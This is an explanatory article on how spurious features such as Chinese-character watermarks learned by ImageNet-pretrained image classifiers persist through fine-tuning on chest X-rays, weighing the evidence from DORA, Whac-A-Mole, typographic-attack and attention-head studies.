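# Persistence of Spurious Pretraining Features Through Fine-Tuning and Transfer Learning

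## What is a spurious pretraining feature, and what does it mean for one to persist?

Transfer learning builds an image classifier in two stages. Developers first train a neural network on a large, general collection of pictures, which is called pretraining. They then adapt it to the task they care about, for which they usually have far fewer pictures. The method works because much of what a network learns from general photographs, such as how to detect edges and textures, is useful for other tasks, though some of it is not. A spurious pretraining feature is a pattern the network learned to detect during pretraining that has no real connection with what the later task's labels mean. Such a feature persists if it outlasts the adaptation, but "outlasts" can mean several things, and people can easily mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

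Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to classify chest X-rays from CheXpert. ImageNet, the source dataset, is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes and is usually the one used to pretrain image networks. Some of the photographs have Chinese characters across them. CheXpert, the target dataset, contains more than 224,000 chest X-rays, each of which may show several findings. The study reported that text detectors inside the network remained after the adaptation.

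### Two ways to adapt a network

The network in that experiment, DenseNet121, passes a picture through a long series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit puts out a number, its activation, which rises or falls with the content of the picture. A detector unit is one that responds reliably to a single pattern, Chinese characters for instance. The last layer takes the activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ of the layer before it (n is 1,024 in DenseNet121) and computes a score for each class k:

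score(k) = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ + b

Each class has its own weights w and constant b. A unit with a large positive weight raises the class's score, and a unit with a weight of zero has no effect on it. ImageNet's classes include "carton" and "broom", which are no use to a radiologist, so the team replaces the last layer with a new one that has a score for each medical finding.

The team then decides what to do with all the other weights. In fixed-feature transfer, it freezes them and trains only the new last layer. In full fine-tuning, it continues to train every weight on the X-rays. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studied both procedures. With frozen weights, a Chinese-character detector always survives because training can't alter it, and the only open question is what weight it gets in the new last layer. Full fine-tuning could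 change the detector, so whether it survives has to be tested.

Many medical developers now do something in between, training only a small set of the model's weights. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, which are large pretrained models whose representations serve as the base for many tasks. It found these parameter-efficient methods in 219 of the studies and full fine-tuning in 118. An ordinary ImageNet network does not automatically count as a foundation model under the review's definition, so a result on DenseNet121 cannot be assumed to hold for the models in these studies.

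### Spurious features, shortcuts and watermarks

A feature is spurious when it predicts the label in some dataset but has no real connection to what the label means. A model takes a shortcut when it uses such a feature to reach its answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

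Their toy demonstration shows why ordinary testing misses this. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star at the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. Testing on fresh pictures from the same source exposes a rule that only memorises the training pictures, but it doesn't expose a shortcut, which fails only when the pictures differ systematically from those in training.

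A shortcut is also called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its master. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) recounts this story and describes an image classifier that relied on a watermark to recognise horses.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature in terms of probability. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label, so P(label | core, spurious) differs from P(label | core). In deployment it adds none, and the two probabilities are equal. In a hypothetical example, among training X-rays with equally cloudy lungs, 70% of those with printed text come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 30% of those without text. At the hospital that later uses the model, the figure is 50% for both groups,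 so the text no longer helps predict pneumonia. Other definitions exist, and the field still has no agreed formal one, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out.

Under the formal version, a spurious pretraining feature can be unrelated to the labels in the fine-tuning data, which the phrase itself tends to hide. If no film in CheXpert has Chinese text, for example, then Chinese text carries no information about pneumonia there. The text detector left over from ImageNet is inactive during adaptation, and it becomes a shortcut only if the adapted model uses it.

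Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) measured how strongly the output classes of 20 ImageNet networks respond to added text. Some of the responsive classes, such as "web site" and "book jacket", are naturally associated with writing, so detecting text helps to recognize them. The class "carton" has no such association, yet it responds to Chinese characters. A feature that is useful for one task can also be spurious for another. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) explains that CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, is sensitive to text because writing in a picture often helps it find the right caption. In PubMedCLIP, a related medical model, the same sensitivity makes X-rays of COVID-19 patients look alike because of annotations on the films, which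 have nothing to do with the disease.

In ImageNet, a "watermark" is visible text or a logo over a picture. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word refers to a hidden mark that a developer builds into a model to prove ownership later. Researchers also test whether these ownership marks survive fine-tuning, but they design the marks to last, so their results are poor evidence about text detectors that a model learned by accident.

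### Three levels of persistence

The claim that the Chinese-character detector persisted in the X-ray classifier can mean three things. At the detector level, a unit in the network still responds to Chinese characters in a picture. At the prediction level, adding characters to an otherwise identical X-ray changes the scores for medical findings. At the harm level, the detector's effect on predictions makes the classifier do worse on the pictures it receives in use, or harms patients.

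A detector can survive without affecting predictions. Suppose the detector is a unit in the layer just before the last one, so it can affect the output only through its weights in the new last layer. Suppose also that added characters raise its activation from 0 to 5. If its weight for pneumonia is 0, the unit changes the pneumonia score by 0 × 5 = 0. If the weight is 0.4, it changes the score by 0.4 × 5 = 2. Phuntsho and colleagues draw the same distinction between a cue that a model encodes and one it relies on. An analyst may be able to recover the hospital or the scanner from a model's internal representation even if the diagnosis depends on neither. To show that the diagnosis does depend on a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue while leaving the clinical content alone.

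Surviving detectors alone cannot support a claim about a fine-tuned model's predictions. *Mark My Words* (Bykov et al.) cites them as an indication that vulnerability to watermarks possibly extends to all fine-tuned models, which reads most naturally as a claim about predictions.

Predictions can also respond to a spurious feature without anyone being harmed. For example, Chinese characters might raise the classifier's estimated probability of pneumonia from 0.10 to 0.60, enough to turn a correct negative into a false alarm. That false alarm never occurs in a hospital whose films never carry Chinese characters. Researchers usually measure persistence at the prediction level with an overlay test, which compares predictions on the same images with and without the pattern, or with the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that an added pattern turns into errors. Both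 measures use images that an experimenter has altered, so neither shows how often such images occur in a clinic.

Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations to sort eight ImageNet classes of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original pictures to 80.5% after they inserted a logo into every one. Many developers would not accept a loss that large, but the loss in practice would depend on how many real pictures carry such a logo. In medicine, a classifier's error may not injure a patient, because a radiologist may overrule it or another test may settle the diagnosis. Measuring how often such errors injure patients requires data from clinical use.

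A model with no detector unit for text may still respond to text, because the response could be spread over many units, none of which stands out. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a spurious pattern, and found that layers throughout the network contributed to shortcut learning. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, while deep layers contributed mostly by losing features that the task required. A search for single units can miss this kind of effect, but an overlay test on the predictions may catch it.

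### How AUC measures a detector

Researchers usually decide whether a unit counts as a text detector by measuring its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In the watermark studies, the score is the unit's activation, the positive examples are pictures with added text, and the negative examples are the same pictures without it.

Take four pictures, two with Chinese characters and two without. Suppose the unit's activations are 0.9 and 0.4 on the pictures with characters, and 0.6 and 0.1 on the plain ones. There are four ways to pair a picture from one group with a picture from the other:

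| With characters | Plain | Is the picture with characters higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that ignores the characters scores about 0.5. A unit whose activation always drops when characters appear scores 0, which is as informative as a score of 1. Bykov and colleagues therefore also report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, so that units scoring 0.25 and 0.75 count as equally sensitive.

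However, the AUC depends only on the order of the activations. If the four activations were 0.012 and 0.011 with characters and 0.010 and 0.009 without, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but with ordinary weights such a small change would barely affect any score in the last layer. A high AUC for text is therefore evidence only at the detector level. Medical papers also use AUC to grade the diagnosis, with sick patients as the positive examples and healthy ones as the negative. The same network can thus have one AUC for text and another for pneumonia, and neither can be used in place of the other.

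### Inherited features and newly learned shortcuts

An X-ray classifier that responds to text may have learned to do so from ImageNet or from the X-rays. The distinction matters because much of the medical evidence on shortcuts concerns only what models learn from clinical data. Geirhos and colleagues retell the best-known case, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example by a metal token visible on the film, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The clinical data contained both the hospitals and their pneumonia rates, which is enough to explain the shortcut, so the case is not evidence that X-ray models inherit shortcuts from pretraining.

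To tell whether an adapted network's response to a pattern comes from pretraining or from the target dataset, Salman and colleagues compare it with a network trained from scratch on the target dataset alone. If both respond to the pattern, the target dataset is enough to account for the response. If the source model and the adapted network respond but the network trained from scratch does not, the response came from pretraining. They call this bias transfer, meaning that a bias from the source dataset persists in the adapted model's predictions. The comparison is not conclusive, because a network trained from scratch on a small dataset may differ in many other ways, including how well it does the task. Their experiments with planted patterns use a tighter control, a second network pretrained on the same source dataset without the pattern.

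The two origins can also combine, when pretraining produces the text detector and the target dataset makes it useful for prediction. The COVID-19 case appears to be an example. PubMedCLIP already grouped X-rays by their annotations, and Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a classifier on two merged collections, only one of which contained COVID-19 patients. Any writing typical of that collection would have helped to predict the disease. A network trained from scratch on the same X-rays might also have learned to use the writing. Comparing the two networks would then show a difference of degree, rather than give a yes-or-no answer about whether the reliance on writing came from pretraining.

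## Which watermark and text features do pretrained image models learn?

The best-documented example is ImageNet's "carton" class, in which many training images have Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that the characters give the names of carton factories or their contact people. They suspect that cartons and this kind of text were already linked in images on the web.

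Training does not discourage a network from using the characters, because they help it recognise cartons in the training set. The training data alone also cannot show that the characters are the wrong feature to use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature stays reliable outside that data.

### How researchers found the carton watermark

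*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for. It computes a relevance map for each picture, which marks how much each part of the picture contributed to the class score. An algorithm then groups similar maps into clusters, and a person inspects the clusters that stand apart. If a network usually relies on the animal in a picture but relies on the same corner in a few hundred pictures, the maps for those pictures form their own cluster.

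SpRAy showed that the horse classifier relied on a watermark, a copyright tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The model treated the tag as a stronger sign of a horse than the horse itself. The tag was also on test pictures, so the model's test score did not reveal the problem.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) took the same approach to ImageNet. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), it showed that VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, relied on the Chinese characters to predict "carton". Carton pictures also often have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom right corner. The network probably didn't learn to use those, because ImageNet pictures are usually cropped to the centre before training, which cuts off the corner.

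Li and colleagues later described the carton shortcut as their own discovery. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it because the characters lie on top of the box, so a relevance map that highlights the middle of the picture looks reasonable. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, has the watermark, and the network ResNet-50 labelled only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of pictures overall. This low accuracy was another clue, but it affected only one class in a thousand and could have had many other causes.

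### How much accuracy an added watermark costs

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues added a half-transparent line of Chinese text across the centre of every validation image and tested a range of models on the altered images. Accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points on average. (Bykov, Müller and Höhne cite 10.6 from the 2022 version of the paper.) ResNet-50 had the largest drop, from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the least affected model lost 3.1 points.

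The average depends heavily on which models are included. The seven ResNet-50 models in the main comparison each lost at least 14.8 points. None of the large vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a grid of patches, lost more than 6.2. Across all 32 models listed in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the average drop is about 9 points.

A fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of the shortcut, because text across the middle of a picture hides part of the object. The carton pictures give cleaner evidence. Text over a box doesn't make the box easier to see, yet adding it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons from 48% to 88%. Every model in the comparison improved on cartons, by 26.7 points on average. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture is worth 2 points and small differences between models mean little.

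ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" across all the pictures rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%. The average for CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions, rose by no more than 0.03 points. CLIP still lost about 4 or 5 points of accuracy, so most of that loss probably has little to do with cartons.

The choice of text matters as well. Li and colleagues tried several on ResNet-50:

| Added text | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
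|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Chinese, "one two three four five six" | −6.1 | +22 |
| Korean, "shortcut" | −12.3 | +34 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| First twelve letters of the alphabet | −5.5 | +4 |

None of these texts mentions a carton factory, so the network responds to the presence of writing rather than its meaning. The team thinks the first line works best because its characters have complex shapes, like those in the training pictures. They chose it for the main test partly because its effect was the largest. The 10.7-point average therefore comes from an unusually effective watermark, and a typical one might cause a much smaller drop.

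Larger pretraining datasets did not remove the shortcut. Some of the models were pretrained on billions of Instagram pictures, but they were then adapted to ImageNet and could have learned to link the watermark with cartons at that stage. CLIP is a better test because it can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels. Adding the watermark still raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a collection of captioned web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP, which could explain the rise. In a second test with only ten carton pictures, two of the four CLIP models showed no gain in accuracy, though all four gave "carton" a higher probability on those pictures.

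### The survey of 20 networks

Li and colleagues measured how one watermark affects predictions, mostly for one class. Bykov and colleagues, in *Mark My Words*, examined which outputs and internal units respond to added text. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four altered copies of the remaining set, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. Each altered picture received a random string of seven symbols, with no intended meaning, at a random position. For the three scripts, the symbols came from each script's 20 most frequent characters.

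The team ran the pictures through 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers and including DenseNet121, the network in the X-ray experiment. For each unit and each kind of text, they computed the AUC, written A, and then

d = max(A, 1 − A).

The measure runs from about 0.5, for a unit that ignores the text, to 1 for a perfect detector.

The classes that responded most strongly to Chinese text had much higher average AUCs than the top classes for other kinds of text, and they included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". Nearly all the networks had sensitive outputs, and in GoogLeNet as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive. A watermark may not change the network's prediction even when an output is sensitive to it, because the output can rise reliably by an amount too small to overtake the correct class.

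The layer just before the output matters more for transfer learning, because a team adapting the network discards the old outputs and keeps this layer. DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had at least several units in this layer with d above 0.95. Bykov and colleagues therefore also tried removing the most sensitive units before training a new last layer.

Some classes had very low AUCs for Chinese text, meaning their scores fell when the characters appeared. Bykov and colleagues interpret these classes as detectors for the absence of a watermark. A network could learn this from its training set, because a picture without Chinese text is less likely to show a carton and so more likely to show something else. The characters might also lower a score by covering the object. The other three kinds of text also covered parts of the pictures but didn't have this effect, which favours the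 first explanation. However, Chinese characters have denser strokes, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Bykov and colleagues presented the survey as a workshop poster in 2023 and described it as the first to identify a large number of affected classes besides "carton". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) had already found filters in a version of VGG16 that respond to watermarks and contribute to the class "safe". (A filter is a unit that detects the same pattern at every position in the image.) When the experimenters set the 20 most relevant of these filters to zero, the network did somewhat worse on safes but could still recognise them by other features.

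### When detecting text is legitimate

The network used the same filters to recognise several classes. The filters were a shortcut for some classes but a valid feature for others, and the study warns that deleting them could damage the network's ability to recognise the classes where their use was valid. This makes the survey's results for Latin text hard to interpret.

Classes such as "web site" and "book jacket" responded most to Latin text, Hindi text and numerals. A network whose "book jacket" score rises when Latin letters appear may have learned that book jackets have writing on them. Brooms have no such connection with Chinese characters. "Monitor" is a less clear case than "broom" because monitors often display text, but a network that had only learned that screens show writing should also respond to Latin letters.

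A text detector that is useful for recognizing book jackets can still cause errors on other images. In Li and colleagues' test, adding English text to images lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by about 6 points, though some of that drop may have come from the text covering the object. Replacing the last layer for a new task removes the book-jacket class but leaves the detector for Latin-script text available to that task.

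### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

ImageNet networks learn other shortcuts besides watermarks. Li and colleagues also measured reliance on texture and background, and found that training methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on another. They call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

One such method trains a network on pictures repainted in other artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicts the class. In ResNet-50, it cut the loss of accuracy on restyled test pictures from 69 points to about 4. But it increased the accuracy gain on cartons from adding a watermark from 40 points to 52. Repainting keeps the shapes of the watermark's characters and sometimes makes them stand out more, and the training had pushed the network to rely more on shape. The other measure of the watermark shortcut, the loss of overall accuracy when the watermark is added,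 shrank from 26.6 points to 17.3.

The team also built UrbanCars, a dataset with two controlled shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, 95% of the cars in each class have a matching background and, independently, 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car. A normally trained network lost 15.3 points of accuracy when only the background didn't match, 11.2 when only the object didn't, and 69.2 when neither did. The last loss is far larger than the other two combined because the network could no longer rely on one shortcut when the other failed.

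Just Train Twice gives extra weight to pictures that a first, briefly trained network gets wrong. In one setting, it reduced the loss from an unusual object to 5.3 points but raised the loss from an unusual background to 23.3. These results are averages over six runs on a dataset with known shortcuts, so they are stronger evidence for the dilemma than the differences of a few pictures in the carton test. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that the field lacked a theory of when the effect occurs. So a developer who picks a pretrained network because it relies less on texture can't assume it also relies less on watermarks.

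### Models that learn to read

CLIP and similar models become sensitive to text in a different way, because reading helps them match pictures with captions. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each class and choosing the most similar caption. Suppose a photograph of a mug has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a mug" and 0.18 with "a photo of a dog". If someone sticks a label with the word "dog" on the mug and the similarities change to 0.26 and 0.31, CLIP's answer becomes "dog". Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts that Goh and colleagues first described it in 2021, using handwritten labels.

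Typographic attacks differ from the carton shortcut because the word's meaning determines which wrong answer the model gives, whereas in the carton shortcut many different texts push the answer towards the same class. A model can resist one and be vulnerable to the other. CLIP lost less than 5 points under Li and colleagues' Chinese watermark, but that text didn't name any ImageNet class.

Recent measurements show that the typographic effect is still large. *Not What You Asked For* cites SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with misleading words in them, on which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of their accuracy on average. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tested five versions of CLIP on four such benchmarks and traced the effect to particular attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the picture. Suppressing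 those heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced general image perception by at most 1%. The change in predictions is evidence that the heads affect the model's answers as well as responding to text.

A few months earlier, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) had also located text-related parts inside CLIP-type models. It tested systems that answer questions about pictures using such a model as their vision component. Suppressing the text-related parts of that component made these systems more accurate when misleading text was present, so the sensitivity carries over into larger systems built on the same model. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to the captions used in training, which suggests that it will affect other models trained in the same way.

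Comparable measurements for watermarks on the vision models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The typographic benchmarks use words that name a wrong answer, whereas a typical watermark is a company name, a web address or a date. The 26% average from SCAM can't be used as an estimate for watermarks, because a photographer's name in the corner of a picture gives CLIP no competing class to choose. *MiMu* (2025), a study of shortcuts in transformers, states that a watermark's style, meaning and position all affect how strongly a model comes to rely on it, but gives no figures.

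## Do the detectors survive inside a fine-tuned network?

Researchers have to look inside a fine-tuned network to find out whether a text detector survives full fine-tuning. Bykov and colleagues examined individual units in DenseNet121, and an October 2026 preprint examined an attention head in a vision transformer. Both studies started with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and looked at them again after training on chest X-rays.

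### How DORA finds suspicious units

The last feature layer of DenseNet121 has 1,024 units, with no labels for what each one detects. DORA narrows down the candidates by searching for units that respond differently from the rest of their layer.

The method first makes a few pictures that strongly activate each unit. An algorithm starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture to raise the unit's activation. After a few hundred adjustments, the picture for a Chinese-character detector contains shapes that look like Chinese characters. Real pictures are less reliable for this purpose because they may not contain the pattern the unit detects. For example, one unit in a CLIP network responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, so the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most are misleading.

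DORA then compares the units by running each unit's pictures through the whole layer. For unit i, it records the average activation of every unit on unit i's pictures, which gives a list of numbers rᵢ. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has three units, with r₁ = (9, 8, 1), r₂ = (7, 9, 1) and r₃ = (1, 1, 9). Units 1 and 2 respond strongly to each other's pictures, so the distance between them is 0.09. Unit 3 responds strongly only to its own pictures, so its distance from each of the others is 0.62.

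Finally, an outlier-detection algorithm flags the units that are unusually far from their neighbours. A person looks at the synthetic pictures for those units. If the pictures resemble writing, the team measures each unit's AUC for detecting added text.

To test whether the distances pick out odd units, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then tried to find the digit outputs from the distances alone. With the version of DORA they later used on ImageNet networks, the AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the outlier algorithm, and was 0.87 for the algorithm they went on to use.

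An outlier unit is only a candidate for a spurious feature detector. DORA flagged six units in the CLIP network. One detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to respond to rare but natural things. DORA can also miss text detectors if a layer has many of them, since they would no longer stand out.

### The text detectors after training on X-rays

In the pretrained DenseNet121, DORA's default setting flagged about 1% of the units, including neuron 768, which detects Chinese characters. It flagged neuron 427, which detects Latin text, only when the team raised the setting to 3.5%, or 35 units.

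The team then trained the network on CheXpert with all weights free to change. They followed the training recipe of the best-scoring CheXpert entry, but used smaller versions of the X-rays and trained one network instead of combining five. The network reached a diagnostic AUC of about 0.88 on the validation set, so it had learned the medical task, and a failed training run can't explain why the detectors survived.

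Neuron 427 had an AUC for Latin text of 0.84 before this training and 0.81 after it. Neuron 768 reportedly behaved similarly, and its AUC for Chinese text was still high. Both neurons also remained outliers when the team ran DORA again.

This is good evidence that full fine-tuning on a large medical dataset can leave a text detector almost intact. However, it comes from one training run and two units, and the study doesn't report how much the other 1,022 units changed. If most of them also kept their old responses, fine-tuning changed little in that layer, and text detectors are not unusually durable.

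The team also measured the AUC only on ImageNet photographs with and without random characters, the same kind of test as in the survey of 20 networks. This shows that the units still detect text on photographs of dogs and brooms, but they may respond differently to text on an X-ray, which produces different activations in the earlier layers that feed into them.

X-rays often have Latin letters printed on them, so neuron 427 may have survived training on CheXpert because it was still useful. Chinese characters are much less likely to appear on those X-rays, which makes them a better test of whether an unused detector survives. However, the study gives no figure for neuron 768's AUC after fine-tuning.

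Bykov and colleagues conclude that "the Clever-Hans effect persisted after fine-tuning", but they measured only whether the units respond to text, not whether the classifier uses that response. They do not report the two units' weights in the new last layer or any diagnosis that changed when text appeared on an X-ray.

### An attention head that favours the corner of the film

ViT-Base/16, the vision transformer in the October preprint, divides a picture into 196 patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. One extra token, CLS, collects information for the final classification. In each of the 12 layers, 12 attention heads move information between tokens. For a given token, a head computes

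output = a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + … + aₙ·vₙ

The attention weights a₁, …, aₙ are positive and add up to 1. The value vⱼ is the information the head takes from token j. An attention map shows only the weights, so it can't show how much information came from each patch.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, ran 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the pretrained model and looked at how each of its 144 heads distributed the CLS token's attention. On the first X-ray they examined, head L8H10 (layer 8, head 10) placed a weight of 0.346 on a single patch in the top left corner, where the film had printed text. Evenly spread attention would have given that patch about 0.005, and the highest weight from any other head was 0.124.

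For each X-ray, they divided the average weight in the top left corner (3 × 3 patches) by the average weight in the centre (6 × 6 patches), which stands in for the lungs. They counted an X-ray as affected if the ratio was above 2. This was true of 123 of the 200 X-rays, whose ratios averaged 57.5, compared with 0.77 for the rest.

Those ratios overstate the corner's importance. The average ratio is so high mostly because the centre received almost no attention. In affected X-rays, each corner patch received an average weight of 0.0164, so all nine together received about 15% of the head's attention, compared with 35% on the first X-ray. The ratio was above 2 in every affected X-ray, so the central patches received at most about 30%. More than half of the attention therefore went to neither region.

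The preprint also doesn't report which X-rays have text in the corner. Affected X-rays had more contrast there, as they would if they had printed text, but their density of edges was about the same as in unaffected X-rays (p = 0.622), which is surprising if text explains why some X-rays were affected.

### The inpainting control

To test whether the text attracts the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi removed it, first by covering the corner with a flat grey square. Attention to the centre rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corner also rose. They attribute the rise in the corner to the contrast between the square and its surroundings.

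They then removed the text with inpainting, which fills in a region so that it blends with the picture around it. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays. Attention to the centre rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected X-rays and stayed about the same in the others (a factor of 0.99).

The control shows that this head's attention depends on the contents of the corner and not only on its position. It is weaker evidence that the head responds to text in particular. Since only 123 X-rays were affected, attention to the corner must also have fallen in at least 35 of the 77 unaffected ones. Any change to the corner would also tend to have the most effect on X-rays where the head already attended strongly to that corner. The preprint doesn't report the reverse experiment, which would add text to a clean corner and measure whether attention moves there.

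The grey square result is hard to reconcile with a text detector. The square measured 56 × 56 pixels and the nine corner patches cover only 48 × 48, so each patch was completely uniform, yet the head gave them more attention than it had given the text.

When the measurement was repeated on 200 X-rays from another collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, 79% were affected. Two other transformers, DeiT-Base (88% of the X-rays) and ViT-Large/16 (80%), also have heads that favour the corner. These checks suggest that the pattern is common in pretrained transformers, but fine-tuning was tested only on ViT-Base/16. The checks also come from the same team and use the same definition of an affected image.

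### Whether the pattern survives fine-tuning

Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned the model in two ways. In partial fine-tuning, they trained only the last two layers and the classifier, and 122 of the 123 affected X-rays stayed affected. This is almost no evidence about whether the detectors survive fine-tuning, because attention in layer 8 depends only on the picture and the frozen weights up to that layer. The head's attention should have been identical before and after, so the one X-ray that changed must reflect some other difference between the two measurements.

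After full fine-tuning, which is the real test, 121 of the 123 X-rays were still affected and four others had become affected, for a total of 125. A net increase of two images is too small to support the preprint's suggestion that fine-tuning may have entrenched the pattern. The average ratio over all 200 X-rays fell from 35.6 to 29.2 (p = 0.009), so the head's bias toward the corner weakened slightly.

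The fine-tuning was also very light, with 15 passes over 200 images, or 3,000 images processed in total. A single pass through CheXpert would be about 75 times as many. The authors also used smaller training steps in earlier layers, with those in layer 8 about half the size of those in the last layer. A head could easily keep its pattern just because its weights hardly moved. The authors acknowledge that 200 images is few, but argue that training would preserve the pattern at any scale because printed text is correlated with how common a disease is at each hospital. They did not test that argument by comparing films with and without text.

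The DenseNet121 result is the stronger evidence that the detectors survive, even though it covers only two units, because that network was trained on far more medical data.

### What removing the head changed

If a classifier relies on L8H10 to use the corner text, removing the head should change its diagnoses, especially on affected X-rays. The experiment used two chest X-ray classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned, rather than the paper's own fine-tuned model. It measured how many of the 200 predicted labels changed when the outputs of the chosen heads were set to zero.

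| Classifier | Heads removed | Labels changed, affected X-rays | Labels changed, other X-rays | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, five classes | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia, two classes | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| CheXpert, five classes | L8H10, L7H2, L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

None of these comparisons shows a detectable effect on affected X-rays. A p-value of 0.340 means that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if removing the head affected both groups equally. The test could also have missed a real effect. Only ten labels changed in the first row, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with a difference of up to 6 percentage points in either direction.

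Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, so other components make up for the missing heads. Transformers often spread information over many components, which would explain the result. A small effect on the final answer doesn't prove that a head does nothing, though. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes a head whose removal barely changed the model's predictions but clearly changed the activations in its own layer.

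However, the three-head experiment supports redundancy less strongly than the preprint claims. The authors chose L7H2 and L9H3 for their concentrated attention and call them carriers of the text signal, but don't show that either head favours the corner. Both attend mostly over short distances, and neither puts more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch. The preprint also doesn't report whether L8H10 still favours the corner in the two classifiers from which the authors removed it.

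A simpler explanation is that the classifiers never relied on the corner text. The inpainting experiment shows that the corner affects where the head's attention goes, but not that any information about the text reaches the diagnosis. A corner patch whose value is close to zero contributes almost nothing to the head's output, however large its attention weight. For example, a corner patch with a weight of 0.35 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.035, while the other patches, with a combined weight of 0.65 and values of 1, contribute 0.65. Later layers can also discard what the head passes on.

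### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so when no patch is useful, the head might still give a lot of weight to a patch that contributes nothing to its output. Researchers call a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content an attention sink.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that sinks can work in two ways. Some let a head do nothing, because the sink's value is close to zero. Others broadcast a shared signal to many tokens. An attention map looks the same in both cases, so the team measured the values and then altered them. Setting the small values to zero made little difference to the model's final representation of the picture, as expected if the head was already doing nothing. Doing the same to the broadcasting sinks made a large difference, but swapping in the sink's value from another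 picture had a much smaller effect, so the broadcast signal was largely the same whatever the picture showed. If L8H10 broadcast a signal like this, it could affect later layers without passing them any information about the text.

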